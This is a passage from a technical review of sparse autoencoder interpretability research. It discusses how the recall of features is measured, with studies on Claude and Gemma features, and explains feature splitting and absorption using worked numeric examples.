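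All 300 descriptions had already scored at least 0.8 in simulation, an older test in which a language model predicts how strongly a unit fires on each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, here over the five texts with the strongest activations and five random ones. Huang and colleagues explain the gap with a hypothetical neuron that fires on "2000" but not "2001", although its description is "years 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand mentions 2001, the five random texts will include such a mention only about 0.5% of the time, and otherwise the description can get a perfect score.

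The same method works for SAE features. EleutherAI had a model write ten texts for each of 300 descriptions of GPT-2 features, and for a significant fraction of the descriptions, none of the texts activated the feature. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *SAEExplainer*, using 300 features from each of two layers in three models. They counted a text as a success if it activated the feature to at least half of its highest recorded activation. With Neuronpedia's standard labels, 16% to 38% of texts succeeded, depending on the model and layer. These figures understate recall as defined here, because a feature can fire well below half its maximum.

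But He and colleagues also report features that didn't fire at all on text matching their labels. Neuronpedia's label for one feature in Gemma 2 9B was about coding syntax and web development, but a text about an HTML template gave zero activation. He and colleagues trained a language model to write descriptions that lead to activating texts, and it described the same feature as references to the Dart programming language. A text based on that description activated the feature more strongly than anything in Neuronpedia's records.

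This kind of failure can occur because the text doesn't contain the concept, because the description is wrong, or because the description correctly identifies the concept shared by the texts that activate the feature, but the feature covers only part of that concept.

He and colleagues show how much depends on the description. These are two of their features at the start and end of the training:

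| First description | Success | Final description | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval ships and their specifications | 0% | Shipbuilding and commissioning, particularly of Royal Navy ships, including their cancellation and fate | 100% |
| HTML tags and their attributes | 0% | HTML tags for superscript | 100% |

He and colleagues tested the same features against different concepts. The second feature detects HTML tags poorly but apparently detects superscript tags well. Both results are correct, and which one matters depends on what the researcher wants to find.

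This also means a researcher can raise the success rate by narrowing the description. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that fires on all pets. Because it fires on every dog, the description "dogs" scores as well as "pets" on this measure, even though "dogs" leaves out cats. He et al. noticed a related problem in their own training: the more they selected descriptions for high activation, the less well the descriptions captured a feature's broader meaning.

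The result also depends on which cases the writer thinks of. EleutherAI considers a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A model given a description that mentions only "stop" might write "don't stop" ten times and test nothing else. The feature would then seem to have perfect recall for "stop", even though it misses most uses of the word. *FADE* (2025) evaluates descriptions with four measures. One of them, clarity, which *Semantic Regexes* (2025) also uses, has the same limitation. Clarity compares a feature's activations on texts written from the description with its activations on random texts. Under the usual definition of its index, if the feature doesn't fire on any of the random texts, its score is the share of written texts on which it fires. That share measures recall only for the cases the writer thought of. Tian and colleagues generate new texts from the feature's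 own examples instead of a description, but they still rely on a writer.

### Word patterns

A word pattern leaves less to interpretation than a written description, because no judge has to decide what counts as a match. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) used an improved version of a program called Neuron to Graph, which turns a feature's examples into short word sequences, some with wildcards that match any word. A computer can then find every match in new text and check whether the feature fires there. The search includes texts on which the feature does not fire.

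A feature's recall for a pattern is the share of the pattern's matches on which it fires, though the paper again calls this the precision of the explanation. One feature in the literature fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Searching for those two phrases would directly measure its recall for them, which could be close to 100%. Searching for "stop" would show that the feature misses most uses of the word, but in simulation the description "stop" gets a high score.

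Patterns built from firing examples can also miss cases. If the volcano feature fires only on news reports, the program might produce "lava flow" and "the volcano erupted" but not "hike up Vesuvius", because no firing example contains that phrase. The feature could fire on every match and still miss all the travel guides. Many concepts also can't be covered by a short list of phrases. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* leaves the same measurement for ordinary English descriptions to future work, because it would require searching a huge number of texts for those that fit the description.

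To measure recall, a test has to select texts because they contain the concept, whether or not the feature fires on them. One way is to have a language model write texts from a description, which measures the feature's recall for that description on the kinds of text a language model tends to write. Another is to search real text for a word pattern, which measures recall for particular phrases. Detection, fuzzing and Anthropic's two evaluations select texts by where the feature fires, so a feature can score well on any of them and still have very low recall.

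## How many cases do coherent features miss?

Arabic script is easy to find without using the feature, because character codes identify it, but no simple program can recognise a discussion of neuroscience. Researchers have therefore used language models, either to find relevant passages in ordinary text or to write new passages that resemble the feature's examples.

The two methods give very different numbers. Three well-known features of Claude 3 Sonnet did not fire on most passages about their concepts, while features of Gemma 2 2B fired on 85% to 94% of new texts on average. Much of this difference probably comes from what each method counts as a case.

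### Searching ordinary text for the concept

The three Claude features are among the four that Templeton and colleagues used to show that an SAE works on a large model. The four were labeled the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure, and monuments and popular tourist attractions. The evidence for precision was good, since Claude 3 Opus gave high scores to the strong firings of all four. The rubric that Templeton and colleagues published runs from 0, for a label that is irrelevant to the whole passage, to 3, for one that cleanly identifies the text on which the feature fired.

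They made only one small check of recall. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fired strongly on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and no other feature had a higher average activation on those sentences. So the feature isn't tied to English. But the opening sentence of an encyclopedia article is a very clear mention of the bridge, so the check gives little evidence about whether the feature fires on passing mentions.

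Two months later, three Anthropic researchers tried to measure recall properly in *Measuring feature sensitivity using dataset filtering* (Turner, Jermyn and Batson, 2024). It appeared in a collection of informal updates, which Anthropic asked readers to treat like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

The researchers had a model rate existing passages, so they didn't depend on a writer who might leave out some kinds of cases. The model only has to notice the subject when it appears. For each of the four concepts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of text, each 128 tokens long, and rated the concept's relevance from 0 to 10. Different versions of Claude gave similar ratings, and the researchers' own spot checks agreed with them. Too few snippets mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, so the researchers were left with three concepts.

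Turner, Jermyn and Batson counted a feature as having detected the concept if it fired on any token in the snippet, so one weak activation among 128 tokens was enough. Even by this generous standard, the three features did not fire on most of the relevant snippets, including some that Claude rated highly.

One missed snippet explains why nerve fibres don't regrow through scar tissue in the central nervous system, and names several proteins that may block them. Claude rated it 10 out of 10 for neuroscience, but the brain sciences feature didn't fire on any of its tokens. The transit feature missed a discussion of ring roads and tunnel-boring machines, and the tourist attractions feature missed a description of Angkor Wat.

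The feature's strongest examples make the neuroscience miss less surprising. In several of them, people recommend books about the brain or ask whether they should study neuroscience. The label "brain sciences" fits both those conversations and a technical passage about nerve fibres. A reader couldn't tell from the examples that the feature might cover the conversations but not the passage.

### Looking for a better feature

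The dictionary may have contained better features for these concepts than the ones Templeton and colleagues picked. To check, Turner, Jermyn and Batson took the snippets rated 9 or 10 and counted how many each feature in the dictionary fired on. The original features ranked somewhere in the top 0.1% to 10%. In a dictionary of a million features, even a feature at the 0.1% mark has about a thousand others ahead of it.

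A high rank on this list isn't always a good sign, since a feature that fired on every comma would also rank high. For brain sciences, the top feature seemed to respond to descriptions of experimental methods in studies of people, whether or not the studies had much to do with the brain. For transit infrastructure, the researchers couldn't work out what the top feature represented.

Feature 1M/11480, from the SAE with a million features, was the exception. It responds to descriptions of the history of tourist attractions, and it fired on every snippet rated 9 or 10 but missed some with lower ratings.

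Even this perfect score may be partly luck, because the researchers searched the whole dictionary of a million features for the one that fired on the most snippets. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, when they matched features of image models to attributes that people had annotated. A larger dictionary gave better matches even when the SAE's weights were random, so they subtracted the score of an untrained SAE from every result. Testing feature 1M/11480 on new snippets would be a similar check.

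Where the original features were inactive, the researchers often found other active features that seemed to contribute to the concept. One tends to fire very close to the word "brain", often in places where the brain sciences feature doesn't. When they charted the 50 features that fired on the most snippets, the snippets seemed to fall into several types, each with a different set of active features. A person would classify all of these texts as brain sciences, but the model's activity on them differs a lot.

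Turner, Jermyn and Batson concluded that the recall of one feature is a poor guide to how well the whole SAE captures a concept, because a family of features may each cover part of it. They compared such families to the Arabic script features in Anthropic's earlier one-layer model. However, they couldn't account for every clear instance of a concept this way, and they left open the possibility that the SAE had failed to find some of the information Claude 3 Sonnet represents about these subjects.

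### Writing new texts from the examples

Rating 160,000 snippets for each concept is too slow for thousands of features, and the result depends on the label. Tian and colleagues designed a faster method that uses no label at all:

1. They run 2 million tokens of text through the model and collect 15 passages on which the feature fires. Ten have the strongest activations, and the other five are a random draw that favours stronger activations. Each passage includes ten tokens on either side of the firing token.
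2. GPT-4.1-mini reads the 15 passages, with the firing tokens marked, and writes ten new texts. Its instructions are to keep whatever the passages have in common and to vary only what varies between them.
3. They run the new texts through the model and the SAE.
4. The feature's recall is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

For a feature that fires on "watermelon", one original passage is about a $600 watermelon, and one new text lists the ingredients of a sorbet. In early trials, Tian and colleagues also gave the writer an automatic description of the feature. The new texts then activated the feature less often, apparently because some descriptions were too broad.

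The detailed analysis used one Gemma Scope SAE with a million features and an L0 of 107. Of 10,000 sampled features, 2,061 passed the filters, and most of these fired on most of their new texts. But among the 1,347 features that a standard test rated as highly coherent, with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6.1%) fired on no more than half of the new texts and 23 (1.7%) on no more than a fifth.

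With only ten texts per feature, a good feature will sometimes score low by chance, but chance can't explain many of the 82. If all 1,347 features had a true recall of 90% and their misses were independent, on average only about two would fire on five texts or fewer.

Eight features with high interpretability scores didn't fire on any of their new texts. Three of them may have failed because the writer put the important words right at the start of the passage. A language model processes text from left to right, so a feature that depends on earlier words lacks the context it needs there. This problem seems minor overall, since about 30% of all new texts had five or fewer tokens before the target word, and most of those still activated the feature.

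The interpretability score in this study comes from SAEBench's detection test, which rarely includes a missed case. The score's correlation with recall was only 0.24. How often a feature fires correlated even more weakly with its recall, at -0.06. Some features had high recall but a low interpretability score. Most of these looked coherent to the researchers, who attributed the low scores to noise in the detection test.

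### Were the new texts fair tests?

A feature could get a low score because GPT-4.1-mini misunderstood its examples. To check for this, Tian and colleagues showed annotators several of a feature's examples and one other text. The annotators rated the text as indistinguishable from the examples, closely related, weakly related or unrelated. They judged 102 texts, all for features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, without knowing where each came from.

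| Source of the text | Texts | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| New text on which the feature did not fire | 62 | 79% indistinguishable, one text unrelated |
| Real passage on which the feature fired | 24 | 83% indistinguishable, 96% at least closely related |
| New text for a different feature | 16 | All weakly related or unrelated |

The missed texts looked almost as much like the examples as real firing passages did. With only 24 real passages, the difference between 79% and 83% could easily be chance. At least one annotator was an author, but the annotators didn't know each text's source, so this probably didn't matter much.

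These misses are harder to explain away than the ones in Claude 3 Sonnet. The passage about nerve fibres visibly differs from a conversation about neuroscience books, so a careful reader could narrow the brain sciences feature's label to exclude the passage. For most of the 62 missed texts, the annotators saw no difference that would justify a narrower label.

Tian and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4.1-mini had just copied the examples, which would have made the test too easy. New texts shared a run of at least five tokens with real passages in 3.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for two real passages. For two new texts written for the same feature, the figure was 4.3%, so the new texts were a little more alike than real ones. If GPT-4.1-mini keeps to the most typical cases, the method will tend to overestimate recall.

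### Wider SAEs miss more

Tian and colleagues used the same method to compare 29 whole SAEs from the Gemma Scope collection, all trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Average recall was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million, so the share of missed texts roughly doubled, from 6–8% to 13–15%. Among SAEs with the same number of features, those with a higher L0 had slightly higher recall.

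Both trends remained when the researchers reweighted the features so that every SAE had the same mix of common and rare ones, so the larger number of rare features in wider SAEs doesn't fully explain their worse scores. Feature absorption is one possible cause, since a wider dictionary has more specific features.

Tian and colleagues then tested 112 smaller SAEs of seven designs from the SAEBench collection. Recall fell with width in all seven designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, whose training is meant to protect general features as the dictionary grows. But the drop was tiny. On Gemma 2 2B, average recall was 0.984 for SAEs with 4,000 features, and the seven designs averaged between 0.978 and 0.986 at 65,000 features.

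All of these averages leave out many features. To be included, a feature had to fire at least 15 times in 2 million tokens. It also had to keep firing on at least 90% of its own example passages after the researchers cut them to about 20 tokens. The second condition matters because a feature that needs a long context may not fire on a short new text that contains the concept, which would look like a miss.

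But these filters removed 51% of the features tested at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a width of a million. The figure of 0.85 to 0.87 for the widest SAEs therefore describes only about one feature in five. Those features are relatively common and depend mostly on nearby words. The filters would probably have removed a sarcasm feature that depends on a whole paragraph.

It is hard to say how often the excluded features miss their cases. The 112 SAEBench SAEs had an average recall of 0.83 before filtering on the shortened passages and 0.98 after. The lower figure includes features that don't fire even on their own shortened examples, so it isn't a better estimate. When Tian and colleagues made the filter stricter or looser, recall in Gemma Scope still fell as the SAEs got wider.

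### Two yardsticks for recall

The two studies seem to contradict each other because they measure recall for different things. Turner, Jermyn and Batson asked whether a feature fires wherever its named concept appears, while Tian and colleagues asked whether it fires on inputs closely related to its own examples.

The volcano feature shows how far apart the answers can be. It fires on 38 of the 100 texts that mention a volcano. Suppose that 40 of the 100 are news reports of eruptions and that all 38 hits are among them. A search for texts about volcanoes would find all 100 and give a recall of 38%. A writer who saw 15 of the feature's examples would see only news reports and write ten more, and the feature would fire on about 95% of those. The two figures are linked:

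$$\underbrace{0.38}_{\text{recall for volcano texts}} = \underbrace{0.95}_{\text{recall for eruption news}} \times \underbrace{0.40}_{\text{share of volcano texts that are eruption news}}$$

The gap grows as the label gets broader relative to the examples. Tian and colleagues say their method works as if they had a perfect description of the feature, one "precise enough to generate indistinguishable examples but nothing broader".

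The label is probably not the whole explanation. Turner, Jermyn and Batson tested three features on real text, all of which Templeton and colleagues had picked because they were easy to interpret. Tian and colleagues tested thousands, with many of the difficult ones filtered out, on text from a language model. The studies also used different language models and had no features in common, so they can't show how much each difference matters.

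Which measure is better depends on the purpose. A feature used to catch harmful requests needs to fire on every kind of harmful request. Someone who wants to know what the feature responds to may care more about whether it fires on texts like its examples, because a miss there means that even the examples are misleading.

Researchers often revise their description of a feature as they study it. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, and then on similar mistakes in C and Scheme. It looked like a typo detector, but it didn't fire on typos in English prose. They tried other kinds of mistake, saw it fire on division by zero and invalid inputs, and settled on "errors in code" as the description rather than calling it a typo detector with low recall. They said they hadn't shown that it covers every kind of code error, and suspected that other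 features handle the rest.

### Paraphrases and small edits

An even stricter test changes only the wording of a text and keeps its meaning. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) paraphrase a text on which a feature fires and check whether the feature still fires. Their main SAEs, trained on GPT-2, keep only the $k$ largest activations.

Features that fire on at least half of all inputs nearly always survived a paraphrase. Rarer ones often didn't. Features that fire on 0.5% to 5% of inputs kept firing 65% of the time in a small SAE and 58.5% of the time in a larger one. The larger SAE had both a greater width and a higher $k$, so the researchers varied the two separately to see which was responsible. These are the averages for the rarer features:

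| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k$ of 32, 64 or 128 | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width of 3,072, 6,144 or 12,288 | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

A higher $k$ clearly reduced recall, while width made almost no difference. Tian and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Their wider SAEs did worse, and those with a higher L0 did slightly better.

Part of the disagreement may come from the starting texts. Tian and colleagues mostly begin with a feature's strongest activations, whereas Huang, Jiang and colleagues include firings that barely make the top $k$. A higher $k$ lets in more of these borderline firings, and a small change of wording can remove them. The firings closest to the cutoff disappeared in 94% of cases, and those farthest from it in 0.6%. The two studies do agree on the effect of width. When Huang, Jiang and colleagues raised the width from about 16,000 to 65,000 on Gemma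 2 9B, keeping $k$ at 64, recall fell from 0.672 to 0.647.

The percentages are only rough estimates. The GPT-2 SAEs that scored 58.5% scored only 46.7% on a larger set of texts. The researchers also averaged the activation vectors of all the tokens in a text before applying the SAE, although the SAE was trained on single tokens. And some lost firings aren't misses, because some features are supposed to track wording. A feature that detects the word "begin" should stop firing when a paraphrase uses "start".

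Adding a word can have a similar effect. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared which features fire on the noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so any feature that stands for shovels should fire in both. They built 200 such sequences with up to five adjectives each, and found a substantial mismatch between how people would judge these changes and how the active features changed.

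When "a shovel" becomes "a yellow shovel", some loss of features is unavoidable in SAEs that allow a fixed number of active features, because a feature for yellow can become active only if another becomes inactive. Also, not all of the features that fire on "shovel" represent shovels. Some may respond to any noun directly after "a", for instance, and those should stop firing when an adjective comes between. The share of features lost therefore doesn't tell us how often the SAE misses a shovel.

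### When the right answer is known

Researchers can count misses in artificial data without searching for the concept. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated activation vectors by adding up directions from a list of 16,384, and recorded which directions went into each vector. To make the data resemble a language model's activity, they made the directions overlap slightly, made some tend to occur together, and made some occur only when a more general one was present. After training SAEs with 4,096 features, they matched each feature to the closest direction on the list and checked when the feature fired.

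The best design had an average F1 score of about 0.88. Precision can't be higher than 1, and this sets a lower limit on average recall:

$$\text{recall} \ge \frac{F_1}{2 - F_1} = \frac{0.88}{1.12} \approx 0.79$$

So these features missed at most about 21% of their cases on average. Linear probes trained on the same data missed 3.2%, with a precision of 98%, so the information was available. A higher L0 raised the SAEs' recall and lowered their precision, as in the first-letter features of Gemma 2 2B.

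Chanin and Garriga-Alonso see the benchmark as a minimum standard because every concept in the data is a single direction, as SAEs assume. An SAE design that struggles on it is unlikely to do better on a real language model. However, the SAEs had only a quarter as many features as there were directions, which made them more likely to mix several directions in one feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they expect a real language model to represent more concepts than any SAE has features.

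For real text, the closest thing to a known answer is human annotation. In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) took about 250,000 words of English text, each labelled with its part of speech, and ran them through Llama 3 8B and an SAE with 131,072 features. For each part of speech, they ranked the features by how much each helped a linear probe recognise it. They then counted how many of the top features were needed for 95% of the words in that category to activate at least one of them.

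Compact groups of features, rather than single features, covered the parts of speech, and the size of the group varied a lot between categories. Klotz and colleagues found something similar in image models, where small groups of features matched people's annotations better than the best single feature did. Their example is a bird with a striped belly. If one feature responds to stripes and another to bellies, neither will match "striped belly" well, although together they contain everything needed to recognise it. In both studies, people decided where the concept was present, so the result doesn't depend on Claude's ratings, as the families in Claude 3 Sonnet do.

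## How does feature splitting divide a concept among several features?

Feature splitting is one reason a group of features may cover a concept that no single feature covers. A small SAE has one feature for the concept, while a larger SAE trained on the same model has several, each firing on only some of the concept's cases. Each of these features can have near-perfect precision but low recall, because the others fire on the cases it misses.

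### Base64 and Arabic script

Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in 2023, after training SAEs of different widths on the same small language model. One of their examples is base64, a way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Their SAE with 512 features had one base64 feature, which seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. The SAE with 4,096 features had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

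The researchers looked into the three features because the one they had been studying missed some base64 strings. That feature fired mostly on letters, and a second fired mostly on digits. They saw no obvious rule for the third until they noticed that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. The third feature fires on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Together, the three features seem to fire wherever the single feature in the smaller SAE did.

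The Arabic script feature belongs to a similar family. Besides the related feature that fires on the prefix "al-", the family includes one for Arabic characters that are split into two tokens. It fires on the first token, and the main feature fires on the second. Someone who tested only the main feature would count the "al-" tokens and these first tokens as misses, although the SAE has other features for them.

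Some split features also differ in how they affect the model's predictions. A feature for the word "the" in mathematical writing makes words like "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. In a larger SAE, a feature for "the" in texts about machine learning makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely instead. This suggests that the model itself treats the two contexts differently. But the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that a split may only improve the SAE's training objective, without recovering anything more from the model.

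### Why a larger dictionary encourages splitting

An SAE's loss penalizes the number of features that fire, not the number in the dictionary. Suppose a model represents a token's first letter with 26 directions, one per letter, and its case with two more, one for uppercase and one for lowercase. If an SAE learned one feature for each of these 28 directions, two would fire on every token, adding $2\lambda$ to the loss. If it instead learned 52 features, one for each combination of letter and case, such as "lowercase l", only one would fire on each token. The penalty would be $\lambda$, and the reconstruction would be just as good.

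A wide SAE may have room for 52 features about letters, but a narrow one may not, because most of its dictionary has to cover other subjects. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) make the same argument in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using three colours and three shapes. A small SAE learns six features, one for each colour and shape, so two of them fire on a blue square. A larger SAE learns a feature for each of the nine combinations, so only one fires. In this view, "lowercase l" is as much a combination of two simpler concepts as it is a part of "starts with L".

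Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studies an idealised SAE that penalises the summed size of the activations. Whenever two features fire on the same data point, a single feature pointing along their sum can replace them and reduce the penalty. If the two directions are at right angles and both activations are 1, for example, the penalty falls from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4. With unlimited width, an optimal dictionary could therefore have a separate feature for every data point. Real SAEs are much too narrow for that, but the penalty still favours such replacements.

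Dorrell also shows that an optimal dictionary can't contain both a "dog" feature and a "labrador" feature that fires only when "dog" does, unless the two point in exactly the same direction. Instead, a feature for each breed can replace "dog", or "dog" can stop firing on labradors, which is called absorption.

### The two features for the letter L

Chanin and colleagues found a simple split in a Gemma Scope SAE (layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, width about 16,000, L0 of 105). Two of its features line up with the linear probe for "starts with L". Feature 7112 seems to fire on tokens that start with a lowercase l, even partway through a word, like the "li" in the surname Søli. Feature 7657 seems to fire on tokens that start with an uppercase L, such as "LIFT" and "Louise".

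Either feature would probably pass an intruder test if the judge paid attention to spelling. The highlighted tokens in the four real examples would all start with the same letter in the same case, and those in the intruder usually wouldn't. But neither feature fires on the tokens starting with L that the other covers.

The following counts are invented. They assume a sample with 400 tokens that start with L, half of them lowercase:

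| Feature (invented counts) | Firings | Firings on L tokens | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7112, lowercase | 198 | 196 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| 7657, uppercase | 194 | 192 | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Either one | 392 | 388 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

A researcher who labels feature 7112 "starts with L" and uses it alone will miss about half of the cases. Using both features, the researcher would miss only 3%.

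### Detecting a split

Chanin and colleagues detect splits with k-sparse probes, adding one feature at a time. If an additional feature raises the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03, they count it as part of a split. For L, F1 jumps when they add the second feature, while for N it hardly changes. They chose 0.03 after looking at curves like these, in which a split raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1. Karvonen and colleagues use the same kind of rule in SAEBench.

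In the invented table, F1 rises by 0.32, much more than in the real cases, possibly because real splits are less even. If both features had perfect precision and together covered the whole concept, a rise of 0.05 to 0.1 would mean the second feature covered only about 10% to 18% of the cases.

The threshold can miss splits into small parts. When precision is perfect, F1 depends only on recall, $r$:

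$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

Suppose one feature covers 80% of a concept and ten others cover 2% each. Adding one of the ten raises F1 from 0.889 to 0.901, an increase smaller than the threshold. The test would therefore detect no split, although a fifth of the cases belong to other features. It would also miss an equal split among a hundred features, since no single addition would raise F1 by more than 0.02. Splits this fine may well exist. One of Bricken and colleagues' larger SAEs had over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts.

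The test can also count a split where there is none. A probe may give a feature a negative weight, so adding a feature that fires on the first feature's false positives could raise F1 without finding any new cases. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by counting a token as detected if any of the chosen features fires on it. An added feature can then raise F1 only by finding cases that the others missed. However, the paper keeps the threshold of 0.03, so its version of the test can still miss small parts of a concept.

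### Is there a right width?

Chanin and colleagues don't think a split like the one for L is necessarily harmful. The two features are easy to find and name, and for some purposes a pair that distinguishes uppercase from lowercase is more useful than a single "starts with L" feature. *Do sparse autoencoders find true features*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggests that too much splitting may be better than too little. Researchers can still trace how a model works if its features are split more than necessary, but features that mix unrelated concepts are harder to use.

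Leask and colleagues ask whether an SAE of any width finds the right set of features. Bricken and colleagues had conjectured that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features", which smaller SAEs only summarise. Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its features can't be broken into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity separately, mostly with SAEs trained on GPT-2 small.

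One test of completeness adds a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one and checks the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and is now adding it twice. The direction of a feature usually predicted the result, so a feature was classed as new if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in one SAE were new compared with an SAE half its size, including one that fires on "make sure". The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete, and its reconstruction was especially poor on inputs where the new features fire.

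To test whether an SAE's features can be broken into smaller parts, researchers trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a first one, which had 49,152 features. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

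These experiments are good evidence that many features of a large SAE share simpler components, but weaker evidence about what those components are. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The researchers also had to choose its width, and its parts might well split again in a wider meta-SAE. Leask and colleagues don't claim to have found the right units. They recommend trying several widths and using the one that works best for the task. Their study covers only two language models and no very large SAEs.

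Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more hopeful about large SAEs. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they argue that if a model builds its activity from a fixed set of atomic features, larger SAEs should recover more of them, including general features and their specific parts. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the feature directions in SAEs with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger SAE they trained.

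They also found a general feature that seemed to split and then come back. For words starting with "a", this is the recall of the most general feature at three widths, broken down by the first two letters:

| Width | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle width, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" activated on 78% to 89% of their own cases, while the general feature did not activate on most of them. The widest SAE had both the general feature and the specific ones.

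Width may not be the main reason for this pattern. Peng and colleagues let the widest SAE use 128 features per text, compared with 32 for the two narrower ones. When they allowed 128 at every width, the dip in the middle disappeared. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active features. This fits the example with 28 or 52 letter features, where splitting lets one feature fire instead of two. It also fits Chanin and colleagues' finding that sparser SAEs have more splits.

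Dorrell's result doesn't necessarily contradict this. In that idealised SAE, every activation adds to the loss, so combining two features always removes some of that added loss. Peng and colleagues' SAEs have a fixed allowance of active features, and using fewer doesn't lower the loss. But they tested only embedding models. It is still unknown whether a general "starts with L" feature would reappear in a wider SAE for Gemma 2 2B, or whether a higher L0 would be enough to keep it.

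### Splits that people can and can't name

The harm a split does depends largely on whether a person can describe the boundary between its parts. The split for L is between lowercase and uppercase, which is easy to describe. Someone who notices that feature 7112's examples are all lowercase can label it "starts with lowercase l" and will probably think to look for an uppercase partner.

The base64 features show that the line between split features can be hard to find. Strings that encode text are clearly different from strings that encode other data once someone decodes them, but the difference isn't visible in the strings themselves. Until Bricken and colleagues worked this out, they had a base64 feature with unexplained misses.

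Sometimes a concept is split in a way that a person wouldn't think of. In another Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that fires on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word fires instead. A reader who saw only the first feature's examples would label it "starts with S" and have no reason to suspect an exception for "short". Finding this exception wouldn't help much in guessing the others. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption and consider it a harmful form of splitting, because the first feature looks as if it covers the whole concept.

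## How does feature absorption make a general feature skip some of its cases?

The "starts with S" feature that doesn't fire on "short" is number 6510 in a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, which has about 16,000 features and an L0 of 59. Chanin and colleagues found that it picks out tokens starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81. That score implies a recall of at least 0.68, meaning the feature fires on at least 68% of these tokens. A linear probe trained on the same activations recognises "short" as an S word, and the model can name its first letter, so the information is present even though feature 6510 doesn't fire.

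Feature 1085 fires instead. It responds to variants of the word, such as "short" and "SHORT", so anyone who read its examples would label it "short". But its direction also contains some of the "starts with S" direction, which the model relies on for this word.

### Which feature carries the first letter of "short"?

Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 0 for perpendicular directions to 1 for identical ones. Feature 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But a feature's contribution to the reconstruction also depends on how strongly it fires. Chanin and colleagues report that feature 1085 fires on "short" about five times as strongly as feature 6510 fires, presumably on other S words. The stronger firing offsets the lower similarity, so feature 1085 adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction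 as feature 6510 would.

To see whether the model uses this contribution, the researchers gave it a prompt with a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by an unsolved one. They took the model's logit (its raw score) for the correct letter and subtracted the average logit of the other 25 letters. Then they ablated the SAE's features on the word in question, setting them to zero one at a time, and measured how much this difference changed. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back in each time, so that only the ablated feature changed.

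Removing feature 1085 lowered the score for "short" by more than 6. No other feature changed it by as much as 0.5. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so a drop of 6 cuts the odds of S against a typical wrong letter by a factor of about 400.

Ablating feature 1085 might instead have had a large effect because it removed the information that identifies the word, leaving the model unable to work out the first letter. To test this, Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from feature 1085 and ablated only the rest of the feature. The large effect disappeared, so the model gets the first letter of "short" from the small part of feature 1085 that points along "starts with S".

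### Why a silent feature lowers the loss

"Starts with S" and "short" form a hierarchy in which the child concept, "short", never occurs without its parent, "starts with S". *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives another example, in which India implies Asia.

Suppose the model represents the parent by a direction $a$ and the child by a direction $b$, where $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular and have length 1. On most S words the activation vector is $a$, and on "short" it is $a + b$.

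If an SAE has one feature for each direction, both fire on "short". If the loss penalises the summed size of the activations (the L1 penalty), the penalty is 2. A single merged feature along $a + b$ reconstructs the same vector with a penalty of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, as in Dorrell's example of two features at right angles. The SAE must still keep the parent feature for the other S words, but that feature no longer has to fire on "short".

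In the toy model that Chanin and colleagues used, the parent occurs in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%. The parent is therefore on its own in 20% of inputs, and the average penalties are:

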